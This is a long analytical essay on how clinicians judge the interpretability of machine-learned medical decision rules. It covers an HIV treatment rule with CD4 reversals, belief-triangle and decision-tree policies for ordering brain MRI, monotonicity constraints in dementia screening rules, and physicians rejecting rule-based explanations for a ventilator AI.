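A treatment can help people in the middle of a range but not those at either end, so a reversal can be plausible. But for the rule to be right about the 30-year-old, the benefit of adding zalcitabine would have to disappear at a CD4 count of 412 and return at 450.

CD4 counts vary too much for doctors to place a patient reliably within such a narrow band. The US guideline page *Laboratory Testing* says that doctors should treat a change between two counts from the same person as significant only if it is at least about 30%. At a count of 430 that is 129 cells, more than three times the width of the band. The 30-year-old could record counts of 400, 430 and 500 on three visits without any real change in health, and the recommendation would change twice. An older US clinical guide, *CD4 and Viral Load*, says that doctors should generally not base treatment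 decisions on a single CD4 value. Even if the benefit did vanish in a narrow band of true counts, the recorded counts would show it less clearly, because many patients recorded at 430 would have true counts outside the band.

The rule's limits suggest how much a patient's CD4 count can change between tests. The trial admitted people with counts from 200 to 500, but the ranges in the rule run from 122 to 771. This is probably because the trial applied its entry limits at screening, as *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023) describes, while the rule uses the count at the start of treatment. If so, one participant's count rose from at most 500 to 771 between the two tests.

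Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, set out how researchers could check such patterns. They first test whether the treatment effect differs between patients, and correct for the number of tests because running enough of them will turn up some difference by chance. To check whether a treatment helps some patients and harms others, they recommend the Gail–Simon test, which is designed to detect a change in the direction of the effect. They learn a rule only if the evidence passes this stage, and then judge it on patients whose data were not used to learn it. They use ACTG 175 to show that evidence of differences across a population may still give no usable signal for individual patients.

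A direct check of the 30-year-old's reversal would compare the two treatments among new patients with counts from 412 to 449, and again among those just below and just above. It would need many patients, because only about 110 of the trial's 1,056 participants, or 55 on each treatment, would fall in the band if their counts followed a bell curve with the average and spread given above. Neither treatment is acceptable now, so researchers could not run a new trial and would have to rely on the old records. These include results that the program did not use. RDocumentation's *ACTG175* lists a CD4 count at about 96 weeks and the time until a patient's count fell by half or the patient developed AIDS or died. If patients in the band also did worse on the combination by those measures, the reversal would be more believable, although the evidence would still come from the patients whose data suggested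 it.

Huang and colleagues used one of those longer-term outcomes, whether a patient avoided AIDS, death and a halving of the CD4 count. In their tree, the only patients who appeared not to benefit from the combination had a CD8 count below 810 and weighed less than 70.9 kg. The 30-year-old has a CD8 count above 810 and the 40-year-old weighs more than 70.9 kg, so the tree places all six versions of the two patients in groups that seemed to benefit. The two rules could both be right, because a treatment that raises CD4 counts at 20 weeks need not prevent AIDS. But the tree supports neither reversal, and a doctor would care more about the longer-term outcome.

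### Counting levels and conditions

Tschernutter and colleagues calculate that an equivalent tree would have 120 levels, assuming that it checks the boxes one at a time. Each box takes up to 24 questions, one for each limit. A patient may meet the first 23 limits and fail the last, and the tree must then start again with the next box.

A better-organised tree can be much shallower. The ten weight limits in the HIV rule divide the scale into 11 intervals, and four questions are enough to find a patient's interval if each question roughly halves the number remaining. Age, CD4 and CD8 also need four questions each, the Karnofsky score needs two, and drug use and haemophilia need one each, so 4 × 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 20 levels are enough for the printed rule. Any rule with five boxes and 12 characteristics needs at most 4 × 12 = 48 levels with this method.

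The shallower tree would still be too large to use on paper. If it asked everyone all 20 questions, it could have up to 175,692 end points, although many of them could be merged. Tschernutter and colleagues are therefore right that five lines are a compact way to write this policy, even though 120 levels exaggerates how deep the tree would need to be.

The policy's size also depends on what one counts, since it has five lines, 28 conditions, 53 limits or 20 levels. None of these figures measures the work of applying the policy to a particular patient. A reader who goes through the rule in order checks five conditions for the 30-year-old at a CD4 count of 400, but 12 at 430 and 13 at 500.

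Such counts also don't measure whether similar patients get similar treatment. A linear score, the format the practitioners rated lowest, cannot produce these reversals. As one measurement rises and the others stay fixed, the total either keeps rising or keeps falling, so it can cross the cut-off only once. Garcia and colleagues also prevent such reversals by requiring that treatment never become less intense as health worsens. A similar restriction would have made the box method less flexible, but it might have helped clinicians more than a shorter rule would.

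### Finding faults in the printed rule

Tschernutter and colleagues say they prefer readable rules partly because medical professionals can use them for "debugging", for spotting biases and for deciding when to trust a recommendation. The reversals support the claim about debugging. Anyone who compares the upper CD4 limit of line 1 with the lower limits of lines 2, 3 and 5 can see them in the printed rule. A neural network could contain similar reversals, but finding them would take a computer and some idea of where to look.

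Readers who follow the email's instructions are unlikely to notice them, however. The email told practitioners to go through the lines until one fitted the patient, which gives the right answer for each patient but never requires comparing two similar ones. The 20-year-old in the email's own example has a CD4 count of 122, the lowest that line 1 allows, and gets the combination. With a count of 121, the same patient would get zidovudine alone, so a slightly weaker immune system would mean less treatment.

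For rules too long to print, Tschernutter and colleagues suggest showing doctors only the box that led to the recommendation. That would make these faults even harder to find. A doctor treating the 30-year-old would see line 1 at one visit and line 3 at another, and both would look reasonable. At a count of 430, the patient would fit none of the boxes and get zidovudine alone, so there would be no box to show. The researchers note that the program could describe the single-drug group instead, but then the patients on the combination would have no box.

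An HIV specialist might also have objected that every line of the rule requires a CD8 count. *Laboratory Testing* advises against monitoring CD8 because nobody has proved it clinically useful, so a doctor who follows that advice may have no recent count to enter.

Because the survey asked nobody to look for faults, its ratings cannot show whether any of the ten practitioners noticed the gaps.

### Five questions the survey could have asked

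Each of these questions has an answer that follows from the printed rule:

1. A patient is 35, weighs 85 kg and has a CD4 count of 420, a Karnofsky score of 90 and a CD8 count of 1,000, with no drug use or haemophilia. What does the rule recommend? *The combination, under line 5.*
2. Which one of these changes to that patient would alter the recommendation: an age of 45, a CD8 count of 2,000, or a history of injecting drugs? *The history of injecting drugs. Line 5 would no longer apply, and no other line would replace it.*
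3. A screen shows "combination" for a 60-year-old who weighs 70 kg, with a CD4 count of 300, a Karnofsky score of 80 and a CD8 count of 900. Does that follow from the rule? *No. Line 1 requires a Karnofsky score of at least 90, and no other line fits.*
4. A patient is 30 and weighs 70 kg, with a Karnofsky score of 100 and a CD8 count of 900. Does the recommendation stay the same as the CD4 count rises from 400 to 500? *No. It changes to zidovudine alone at 412 and back to the combination at 450.*
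5. Which of the 12 characteristics does the rule never use? *Gender, race, homosexual activity, symptoms and earlier HIV treatment.*

Question 1 is harder than the examples in the email because the reader must reject four lines before finding the one that fits. Question 4 is the most useful of the five for safety, because a doctor can predict individual cases perfectly and still not realise that the advice reverses. The last question tests whether respondents noticed what was missing, especially earlier HIV treatment.

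Even ten respondents could have produced informative results. Questions 1, 3 and 4 each have two possible answers, so if all ten practitioners guessed, nine or more would get any given question right only about 1% of the time. The questions would have lengthened a five-minute survey, and some busy doctors might not have replied. But the researchers could have compared each person's rating with their answers to see whether those who called the rule transparent were the ones who could use it.

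## Clinicians compare pictures of a policy for ordering brain scans

Tschernutter and colleagues told respondents which of the three systems was the researchers' own. Two related studies of brain scans for suspected dementia avoided this problem, because the clinicians did not know which display the researchers had invented. The clinicians compared several ways of displaying a policy instead of rating each system separately.

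Unlike the HIV rule, which was an attempt to improve on existing treatment, these policies describe what doctors already do. A program learns them by imitating doctors' decisions, so a good score means that a policy predicts those decisions well, not that patients would benefit if doctors followed it.

Both studies use records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research database, and cover about 1,600 patients with visits six months apart. At each visit, the patient receives a score on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR-SB), where a higher number means greater impairment. The doctor may also order an MRI scan, which shows the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The program predicts whether the doctor orders the scan.

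### Beliefs as points in a triangle

*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called INTERPOLE. It assumes that the doctor is never quite sure of the patient's condition and holds a belief about it, which consists of a probability for each of three states: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia. Because the probabilities add up to 1, any belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle with a state at each corner. A point on the MCI corner means the doctor is certain of MCI, and a point in the middle means the doctor considers all three states equally likely.

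After each visit the belief moves according to Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the doctor's action and z is the result that follows. T is the chance that the patient moves from state s to state s′, O is the chance of seeing z in state s′, and the sum runs over the old states. INTERPOLE estimates the values of T and O that the doctor appears to believe, which may differ from the true values.

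A simulation in the same study shows why this matters. A simulated doctor must decide whether a patient is healthy, using a test that is wrong 40% of the time for healthy and ill patients alike. The doctor wrongly believes that the test misses only 20% of ill patients. Starting from even odds, one negative result makes this doctor 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% sure that the patient is healthy, and a second makes the doctor 90% sure. With the correct error rates, the figures would be 60% and 69%. If the doctor stops testing after two negative results, a method that assumes the doctor knows the true error rates gives a stopping threshold of about 70% certainty, while INTERPOLE correctly recovers about 90%.

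Both accounts fit the same behaviour, and the researchers could tell which was right only because they had programmed the simulated doctor. Nobody recorded what the ADNI doctors believed, so nobody can check the beliefs shown in the triangles drawn from the real data. Hüyük and colleagues say that they use INTERPOLE to explain how doctors effectively behave, not to identify their real intentions.

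INTERPOLE turns beliefs into decisions by giving each action a reference point and favouring the action whose point is closest to the current belief. With two actions, the boundary is a straight line across the triangle, and the doctor is more likely to order a scan when the belief lies on one side of it than on the other.

The usual alternative is a reward function, which gives each action a number in each state. The program picks numbers that make the doctors' choices make sense as attempts to maximize the total reward. To recover the policy from these numbers, a reader has to work out which choices would achieve the highest total over several visits.

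### Nine clinicians choose a display

Hüyük and colleagues consulted nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. After a short presentation explaining the data, rewards, beliefs and the triangle, the clinicians were given two questions. Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which display expressed it most easily.

The first hypothesis was that a patient's MCI "only became apparent after the first MRI was ordered". The clinicians ranked three displays of the patient's history: a list of the most recent measurements, a table of measurements from every visit, and a triangle showing the sequence of beliefs. The main entries in the table were these:

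| Visit | CDR-SB score | Category | Hippocampus on MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | Questionable impairment | No scan |
| Month 6 | 1.5 | Questionable impairment | No scan |
| Month 12 | 2.0 | Questionable impairment | 6,004 mm³, below average |
| Month 18 | 1.5 | Questionable impairment | 5,630 mm³, below average |
| Month 24 | 3.0 | Questionable impairment | 5,980 mm³, below average |

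All nine clinicians put the triangle first. If clinicians in general had no preference between the triangle and the table, all nine would prefer the same one only about 0.4% of the time.

The second hypothesis was that doctors are less likely to order an MRI the more normal a patient appears. This time, seven clinicians chose the triangle with its boundary and two chose a table of six rewards. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time (two-sided sign test), so this result is much weaker than the first.

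Stating a hypothesis gives clinicians a definite standard for choosing a display, which the HIV survey's rating scale did not. But the researchers chose both the displays and the hypotheses, and the first hypothesis suits the triangle unusually well. It is about when something became apparent, and therefore about belief, which is what the triangle shows. The list of recent measurements leaves out earlier visits, so it could not express any hypothesis about timing. If the hypothesis had been that the patient's score doubled between months 18 and 24, the table would have been the obvious choice.

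The second question has a different complication, because the boundary and the rewards came from two separately learned policies. The clinicians were therefore comparing two accounts of the doctors' behaviour as well as two formats. These are the rewards they saw:

| State | Reward for ordering an MRI | Reward for not ordering one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.149 | −0.128 |
| MCI | 0.475 | −0.115 |
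| Dementia | 0.037 | −0.096 |

A reader has to compare three pairs of numbers in the table to find that the scan is the worse option only for a normal patient. Unlike the hypothesis, though, the table suggests that the advantage of scanning is much larger for MCI (0.590) than for dementia (0.133).

Both questions also compared a picture with numbers. One clinician wrote that pictures are always easier to understand than tables, and another that a diagram is "always better than no diagram". These two would presumably have preferred many other diagrams to numbers. Including a bar chart of the rewards or a line graph of the patient's scores would have helped to show whether clinicians liked seeing beliefs and boundaries in particular or just liked pictures.

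### The comments behind the votes

Hüyük and colleagues printed all the answers, along with comments from six of the nine clinicians. Four of the six had trouble understanding the triangle, though all four chose it in both questions. One asked how the dots were computed, and another asked how the program obtained the boundary and whether it always had to be parallel to a side (it can run at any angle). A third could not interpret the scale along the sides, and a fourth could not tell what a shift from one place to another represented.

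Their votes are strong evidence of a preference, but they don't measure understanding. A clinician can see a dot jump towards the MCI corner and agree that this expresses the hypothesis without knowing what made it jump. The last of the four clinicians called the triangle the clearest illustration but also the one that "conveys the least actual data". The clinician also objected that cognitive function is a continuum, not three separate states, and that the side of the triangle joining normal to dementia suggests a direct route between them, when patients usually pass through MCI.

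The most informative comment came from a clinician who thought the first hypothesis was false. The clinician said that guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of impairment, such as those that need surgery, and that a 2020 Cochrane review had found MRI too inaccurate to use as an additional test for early dementia. The clinician also said that the patient's condition became apparent at month 24, when the CDR-SB score reached 3.0, and that a slight worsening of the score had probably prompted the scans. The clinician still voted for the triangle as the display that best described "your (false) hypothesis", and added, "I really like the triangles".

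The researchers counted this answer in favour of their method, which is fair, since they had asked only how well each display expressed the hypothesis. But it was the table, which came second, that helped the clinician find the fault, because the objection relies on how the scores changed over time and the triangle doesn't show that.

INTERPOLE could not have found it, because the program receives the category and not the score. All five of this patient's scores fall under "questionable impairment", so the rise from 1.5 to 3.0 was missing from the data the program learned from. The only recorded change in its input was the arrival of scan results at month 12, so it is unsurprising that the resulting picture links the diagnosis to the scan.

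The objection also affects one of the study's main examples. Hüyük and colleagues use INTERPOLE to look for belated diagnoses, in which a doctor skips a scan that was expected under the learned policy and a later scan makes the diagnosis nearly certain. They find this pattern in 6.5% of patients. The patient in the survey, who had no scan at the first two visits, fits their description. But if MRI mainly serves to rule out other diseases, a late scan need not mean a late diagnosis. A forced choice between displays doesn't record such objections, and the researchers learned of this one only because the clinician volunteered it. It also doesn't let clinicians reject every option, as physicians in some other studies did.

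### A tree that changes with the patient's history

A year later, *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) used a decision tree to represent the policy for ordering the same scans. Van der Schaar had also worked on INTERPOLE, so the paper is partly a research group's criticism of its own earlier method. Pace and colleagues object that the triangle does not show how a patient's measurements lead to a belief, and they want a policy that maps measurements directly to the doctor's action.

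An ordinary tree uses only the current visit, but doctors also remember earlier ones. POETREE gives the tree a memory of eight numbers. At each visit, the tree's inputs are the patient's CDR category, the previous scan result and these eight numbers. The end point that the patient most probably reaches gives a probability for each action, a prediction of the next measurements, and eight new numbers for the next visit. The new numbers shift the tree's thresholds, so the same tree can look different on the page at each visit.

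The program starts with a small tree and grows it by splitting end points with new questions. It keeps a split if predictions improve on patients set aside for checking, and stops when no further split helps. The resulting trees are about three levels deep.

Three example patients show how the policy works. Patient A is healthy, with a normal score and a hippocampus of average size, and the tree predicts no further scans unless that changes. Patient B has questionable impairment and a small hippocampus, and the tree predicts a scan at each visit until the impairment becomes severe. Patient C already has severe impairment and a small hippocampus at the first visit, so the diagnosis is clear and the tree predicts no scan.

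The triangle's geometry allows the last case, since a straight line can separate the MCI corner from the other two. Pace and colleagues nevertheless say that INTERPOLE cannot represent it, because the regions for "no scan" would have to be separate. The boundary that INTERPOLE learned from ADNI did not capture the drop in scans after a dementia diagnosis. The reward table, which seven of the nine clinicians had passed over, gave at least a hint of that drop.

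The eight memory numbers are harder to explain. A doctor can follow the tree for today's visit but cannot see why a threshold has changed since the last visit. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the physicians they consulted also raised it.

### Five clinicians put the tree first

The survey for POETREE involved five practising UK clinicians of differing seniority. They saw a presentation on three kinds of policy without being told which the researchers had developed. Pace and colleagues report that all five ranked the tree as most interpretable, the triangle with its boundary second, and a neural network last.

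The triangle won both comparisons in the first study but lost to a tree in the later one. These results are compatible, because clinicians may well prefer a triangle to a table of rewards and a tree to a triangle. But each comparison shows only which of the tested displays did better. If the first study had included a tree, Hüyük and colleagues might have reported that clinicians preferred trees.

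Ranking first also means less when one competitor is weak. The researchers illustrated the neural network by listing its eight memory numbers at each visit, beginning with +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.0 for patient A. Nobody could read a doctor's reasoning from such a list, so the network was almost certain to rank last. The important comparison is between the tree and the triangle, on which all five clinicians agreed. That is the strongest result possible with five people, but if clinicians in general had no preference, all five would still agree in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

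The clinicians also rated how well they could understand the decision-making process, out of ten. The last column below gives each policy's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of a scan to a randomly chosen visit that included one than to a randomly chosen visit that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Policy | Clinicians' score | AUROC on ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, no memory | 9.3 | 0.53 |
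| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
| INTERPOLE's triangle | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 |

POETREE, the researchers' own method, scored second to an ordinary decision tree. The ordinary tree is easy to read but predicts the doctors' decisions hardly better than chance, and Pace and colleagues call it overly simplistic. The clinicians' scores do not follow predictive performance at all, which is reasonable because they were asked to judge clarity. A hospital that chose a policy by these scores alone would pick the ordinary tree, which explains almost nothing about who gets a scan.

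None of the policies predicts scans well. The AUROC for INTERPOLE is puzzling because Pace and colleagues obtained 0.44 when they ran the method themselves, while Hüyük and colleagues had reported 0.60 on nearly the same patients. If 0.44 is right, the triangle would be a clear picture of a policy that doctors do not follow.

Pace and colleagues report an average score of 9.3, which five whole-number scores cannot produce because their mean must be a multiple of 0.2. Every average in the study would fit three raters giving whole-number scores, but some clinicians may instead have given half marks. The paper gives only averages and a summary of the comments, not individual answers as the first study did, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

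Those comments partly explain the tree's success. The clinicians said that a flow chart was closest to how they work, eliminating possible diagnoses one after another. They also repeated several complaints from the first survey, including that the triangle hides the usual progression from normal to MCI to dementia and doesn't show how measurements determine a position. Familiarity probably contributed too, since many clinical guidelines are already trees. This is a practical advantage, but it makes it hard to tell whether a high clarity score means that the format is clear or only that it is familiar.

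Blinding may also have been incomplete. One of the surveyed physicians helped Pace and colleagues turn a published guideline for Alzheimer's disease into a tree, which they used as a starting point for training in a separate experiment. If this happened before the survey, that physician could easily have guessed which method was theirs. Even complete blinding would hide only who made a display, and clinicians could still see that it was new to them. Those in the first survey had probably seen tables of measurements throughout their careers but never a triangle of beliefs.

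### The displayed tree and the trained tree

Doctors read a simplified version of the tree that POETREE trains. Each question in the trained tree multiplies all the measurements and the memory by learned weights and adds them up. To make the questions readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the measurement with the largest weight in each and fold the memory into the threshold.

The displayed question can give a different answer from the trained one. Suppose the trained question is whether 0.6 × (impaired score) + 0.5 × (small hippocampus) exceeds 0.7, where each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Only patients with both pass. The displayed question is whether the impaired score alone, which has the larger weight, exceeds 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. No patient can pass this one, because the impaired score is never more than 1.

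Pace and colleagues tried two corrections that put values for the dropped measurements back into the threshold. One uses the values that the tree predicted at the previous visit. If it had predicted 0.8 for a small hippocampus, the threshold in the example would become (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5, and the question would be only whether the score is impaired. A patient with an impaired score and a hippocampus of normal size would still be sent down the wrong branch. The other uses the actual measurements, but the researchers note that these are unavailable when the thresholds have to be set.

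The table shows how often each version matched the doctors' decisions, for scans in ADNI and for antibiotics in MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients:

| Version of the tree | ADNI | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Single thresholds, no correction | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Corrected with predicted measurements | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Corrected with actual measurements | 76.9% | 77.8% |

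Simplifying the tree loses 2.9 percentage points on ADNI and 4.0 on MIMIC. The usable correction recovers 0.7 points on ADNI and 0.1 on MIMIC. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero, given standard errors of up to one point. Actual measurements would recover about three quarters of the loss on ADNI and half on MIMIC.

The 2.9-point loss is larger than it sounds, because high accuracy is easy to reach on these data. Pace and colleagues call the simplified trees' performance excellent, but an ordinary tree in the same study matched 69% of decisions with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at telling the visits apart. The trained tree's accuracy is about nine points higher than that, and simplification removes roughly a third of this advantage.

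The fidelity of the displayed tree is also largely unknown, because the figures show how often each tree agrees with the doctors, not how often the two trees agree with each other. Their accuracy on ADNI differs by 2.9 points, so they must disagree on at least 2.9% of decisions. They could disagree on as many as 47.7% if their mistakes fell on entirely different visits. The true figure is probably much closer to the lower end, since one tree is derived from the other, but the researchers could have reported it directly.

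They also prune the displayed tree by removing any branch that the patients set aside for checking have, on average, less than a 5% chance of reaching. Some of these branches start with an impossible threshold, like the one in the example. Others contradict an earlier answer, such as a branch for patients without a small hippocampus below a branch for patients with one. Removing such branches makes the tree more sensible and lowers accuracy by less than 2%. However, the 5% rule would also remove a sensible branch for a rare kind of patient, and a doctor may need an explanation most when a patient is unusual.

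The clinicians saw the simplified tree, so their score of 8.3 applies to that tree. The AUROC of 0.62 listed beside the score matches that of the trained tree. The simplified tree has an AUROC of 0.59, the same as the neural network that the clinicians found unreadable. If a hospital used the trained tree for its predictions, the simplified tree would be only a post-hoc explanation, and doctors could not tell by looking at it where the two trees differed.

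Pace and colleagues got the trained and simplified trees to perform equally well by penalising extra weights more heavily as training went on, which pushed each question towards a single measurement. Both trees then had an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.52. Doctors could read the simplified tree with little worry about its fidelity to the trained one, but it would barely distinguish patients who get a scan from those who don't.

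## Physicians accept or refuse rules on medical grounds

In the HIV and brain-scan surveys, clinicians compared different formats, so their answers reflected both a display's appearance and its medical content. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) kept the format the same and changed the content. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, they showed two neurologists short if-then lists for detecting early dementia, many of which treated signs of illness as signs of health. These lists diagnose patients rather than choose treatments, but doctors have the same reason to object to a bad list as to a bad treatment rule.

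### Wrong answers as evidence of health

The data came from a registry of patients examined for Alzheimer's disease. Each patient had taken two short tests, with tasks such as giving the date, saying the months backwards, and repeating a name and address, then recalling it minutes later. Doctors normally add up the score and compare it with a cut-off. Pazzani and colleagues instead gave a program called FOCL the score on each question and the patient's age, sex and years of education, and the program learned to separate normal patients from mildly impaired ones.

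This is one of the lists it produced:

1. IF more than 5 years of education AND does not know the date AND does not know the name of a nearby street, THEN normal.
2. OTHERWISE, IF more than 2 repetitions needed to learn the address AND older than 86, THEN normal.
3. OTHERWISE, IF more than 9 years of education AND fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, THEN normal.
4. OTHERWISE, impaired.

Four of the seven conditions are backwards. For example, a 70-year-old with eight years of education might learn the address at the first attempt and recall it perfectly. If this patient knows neither the date nor the street, line 1 gives "normal". If the patient knows both, no line applies and the result is "impaired".

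Pazzani and colleagues give two explanations for such conditions. FOCL builds each line one condition at a time, and by the end of a line few patients are left, so a coincidence among them can look like a pattern. Several conditions may also separate the patients about equally well, and the program may happen to pick one that makes no medical sense.

Pazzani and colleagues' remedy is a monotonicity constraint. The user tells the program whether each characteristic makes impairment more or less likely, and the program may use it only in that direction. For example, a worse test result may never count as evidence of health. They also specified that impairment becomes more likely with age and less likely with education. If every line obeys these constraints, no patient can move from "impaired" to "normal" by giving a worse answer to a question.

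The same idea would have prevented the CD4 reversals in the HIV rule. If its boxes could set only upper limits on the CD4 count, the rule could not stop recommending the combination as a patient's count rose and then recommend it again at a higher count.

The constraints did not reduce accuracy. Over 50 random divisions of the data into 210 patients for learning and 105 for testing, FOCL was right 90.7% of the time with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The lists learned without constraints had an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 violated the constraints.

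As a check, the researchers reversed every constraint, so that the program had to treat wrong answers as signs of health and old age as protective. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%, still above the 86.7% of C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. Lists learned this way could hardly be this accurate unless most of the patients belonged to one of the two groups. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a list made medical sense.

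### Two neurologists and 32 lists

For the survey, Pazzani and colleagues drew 16 random samples of 200 patients and learned two lists from each, one with the constraints and one without. They gave each neurologist the lists on separate sheets, in random order. For each list, they asked "How willing would you be to follow the decision rule" in screening for impaired patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

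One neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was to produce comprehensible rules. The other had no connection with it and did not know its goals.

| | Project neurologist | Outside neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness, lists without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean willingness, lists with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of willingness with number of violations | .433 | .623 |
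| Correlation of willingness with number of conditions | .208 | .020 |

The paper reports the correlations without signs, but more violations presumably went with less willingness. Both neurologists preferred the constrained lists (p < .001 for each). Format cannot explain this preference, because all 32 were if-then lists and the two kinds differed by less than 10% in average length. Length made practically no difference to the outside neurologist, so measuring interpretability by counting conditions would have missed what mattered to this reader.

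The p-values measure how consistently each neurologist chose among lists, not how neurologists in general would choose. For that question the sample is two people, one of whom knew what result the researchers hoped for.

The outside neurologist's scores are also very low. An average of 0.25 over 16 lists is a total of 4 points, so if the scores were whole numbers, at least 12 of the unconstrained lists got a zero. The constraints raised the average to 2.38, which is still much closer to refusal than to acceptance. Pazzani and colleagues did not report the neurologists' reasons, but the constrained list that they print suggests one:

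1. IF more than 5 years of education AND fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, THEN normal.
2. OTHERWISE, IF more than 11 years of education AND fewer than 2 errors saying the months backwards, THEN normal.
3. OTHERWISE, IF more than 17 years of education, THEN normal.
4. OTHERWISE, impaired.

Every condition points in the expected direction. But lines 1 and 2 already class as normal anyone with more than 17 years of education who did well on either task, so line 3 applies only to highly educated patients who did badly on both, and it classes them as normal too. According to a clinical article in Practical Neurology (2026), highly educated patients may score in the normal range on brief tests despite clear decline in daily life. A highly educated patient who fails two tasks should therefore worry a doctor more than most.

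The three researchers later repeated the comparison on two data sets, one on dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), they report that the constrained rules were at least as accurate and that experts were, on average, more willing to use them.

### Extra conditions can make a rule more convincing

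If clinicians judge a rule by what it says about medicine, they may not prefer a shorter one. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) tested the usual assumption that people prefer short rules. Their participants were paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, not clinicians, and the rules were about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities.

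Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the long rule used four physical properties to predict that a mushroom was edible, and the short rule used only its odour. Across 1,002 answers on 158 pairs, participants preferred the longer rules in two of the four subjects, mushrooms and cities. Length made no significant difference in the other two, traffic and films.

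They connect this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, although it never can be. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) adds that people may prefer a rule that resembles their mental picture of a category, even if it separates cases less well. Preferring a longer rule can be reasonable, because an extra condition can make a rule more reliable for the cases it still covers. In this experiment, however, the researchers mostly paired rules that were about equally reliable and covered similar numbers of cases.

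Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected learned rules as too short and preferred an explanation that listed every characteristic for and against the conclusion. In another study, experts found rules more plausible when researchers displayed supporting facts that the rules did not use. Someone could therefore raise doctors' approval of a rule by adding true but unnecessary details, without improving the rule.

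### A rule explanation that physicians wanted removed

While the neurologists objected to particular lists, physicians in a recent study of mechanical ventilation objected to showing rules at all. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for a system that will recommend ventilator settings, such as the amount of air per breath, in intensive care. The researchers tested a mock-up with four physicians and, separately, four nurses at a German university hospital. The physicians were trainees in anaesthesiology who belonged to a research group involved in the project.

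One part of the mock-up was a post-hoc, rule-based explanation. It showed simplified rules that approximated how the system had calculated its recommendation, either as an if-then sentence or as a decision tree with the relevant path in blue. The physicians looked at it in silence, discussed it, answered a question about it as a group, chose between the two versions and then rated their choice individually.

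They answered the question correctly and preferred the if-then sentence. Three of the four agreed that the explanation was easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. All four disagreed that it was suitable for everyday clinical work, and they agreed as a group that it should not be on the screen. One wrote "False security." Another wrote that it gives a false sense of being able to understand the model but "only represents it incompletely". Because of these strong objections, Jung and colleagues did not show the explanation to the nurses.

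The question, "What information do you get from this view?", was easy. A correct answer shows that the group knew what kind of explanation they were looking at, but not that each physician could use the rule to predict a recommendation. Still, the answer and the ratings both make confusion an unlikely reason for the refusal.

These four physicians had also taken part in earlier stages of the project. In one stage, future users had picked this explanation and four others from 17 sketches in a questionnaire, so some of the physicians may have helped to choose the explanation they later rejected. The discussion or one persuasive colleague could have changed their minds, but this is hard to tell from group sessions.

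The physicians gave three reasons for removing the rules. All of them apply to a rule that approximates a model, but only one clearly applies to a rule that makes the recommendations itself:

| Reason | Rule that approximates the model | Rule that is the model |
|---|---|---|
| Users would think the system is simpler than it is | Applies | Does not apply, because the system is as simple as it looks |
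| Inexperienced users could learn rules that are wrong or clinically unvalidated, without knowing it | Applies | Applies |
| The screen would need extra space or effort to explain that the rules are approximate | Applies | Does not apply |

The study is therefore weak evidence against rules such as the one for HIV, and stronger evidence against showing a simplified tree while a different model makes the recommendations. All three objections would apply to POETREE's simplified tree if a hospital used the trained tree behind it to make the recommendations.

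The worry about inexperienced users applies in both cases. A trainee who saw the first dementia list every day might come to believe that needing many repetitions at age 87 is a good sign, and that belief would be no safer if the list matched the model perfectly. A hospital can at least validate a fixed rule before anyone uses it, but nobody can check every rule in advance if the software generates a new approximate one for each recommendation.

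The physicians were objecting to the risk of medical errors in the system's reasoning, and to the likelihood that less experienced colleagues would miss them. They could not have found an actual error, because the mock-up contained no rules from a trained model. Jung and colleagues were designing the screen independently of any choice of algorithm.

### Plausible rules and correct rules

A clinician who refuses a rule on medical grounds is comparing it with existing medical belief, which may itself be wrong. That gives four possible combinations:

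| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Recalling an address with few mistakes counts towards "normal" | More than 17 years of education means "normal", even after failing two tasks |
| Implausible | Beta-blockers help patients whose hearts pump weakly | Patients over 86 who need many repetitions are "normal" |

Recalling the address is a simple case, because a good answer means the same thing in the program as it did to the test's designers. Doctors will readily and rightly accept such a condition, although they will learn nothing new from it.

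Readable rules are supposed to expose errors like the rule about patients over 86. According to Practical Neurology, 35% to 50% of people over 85 meet the criteria for dementia. An 87-year-old who struggles to learn an address needs a proper examination, so a doctor who refuses the rule protects that patient.

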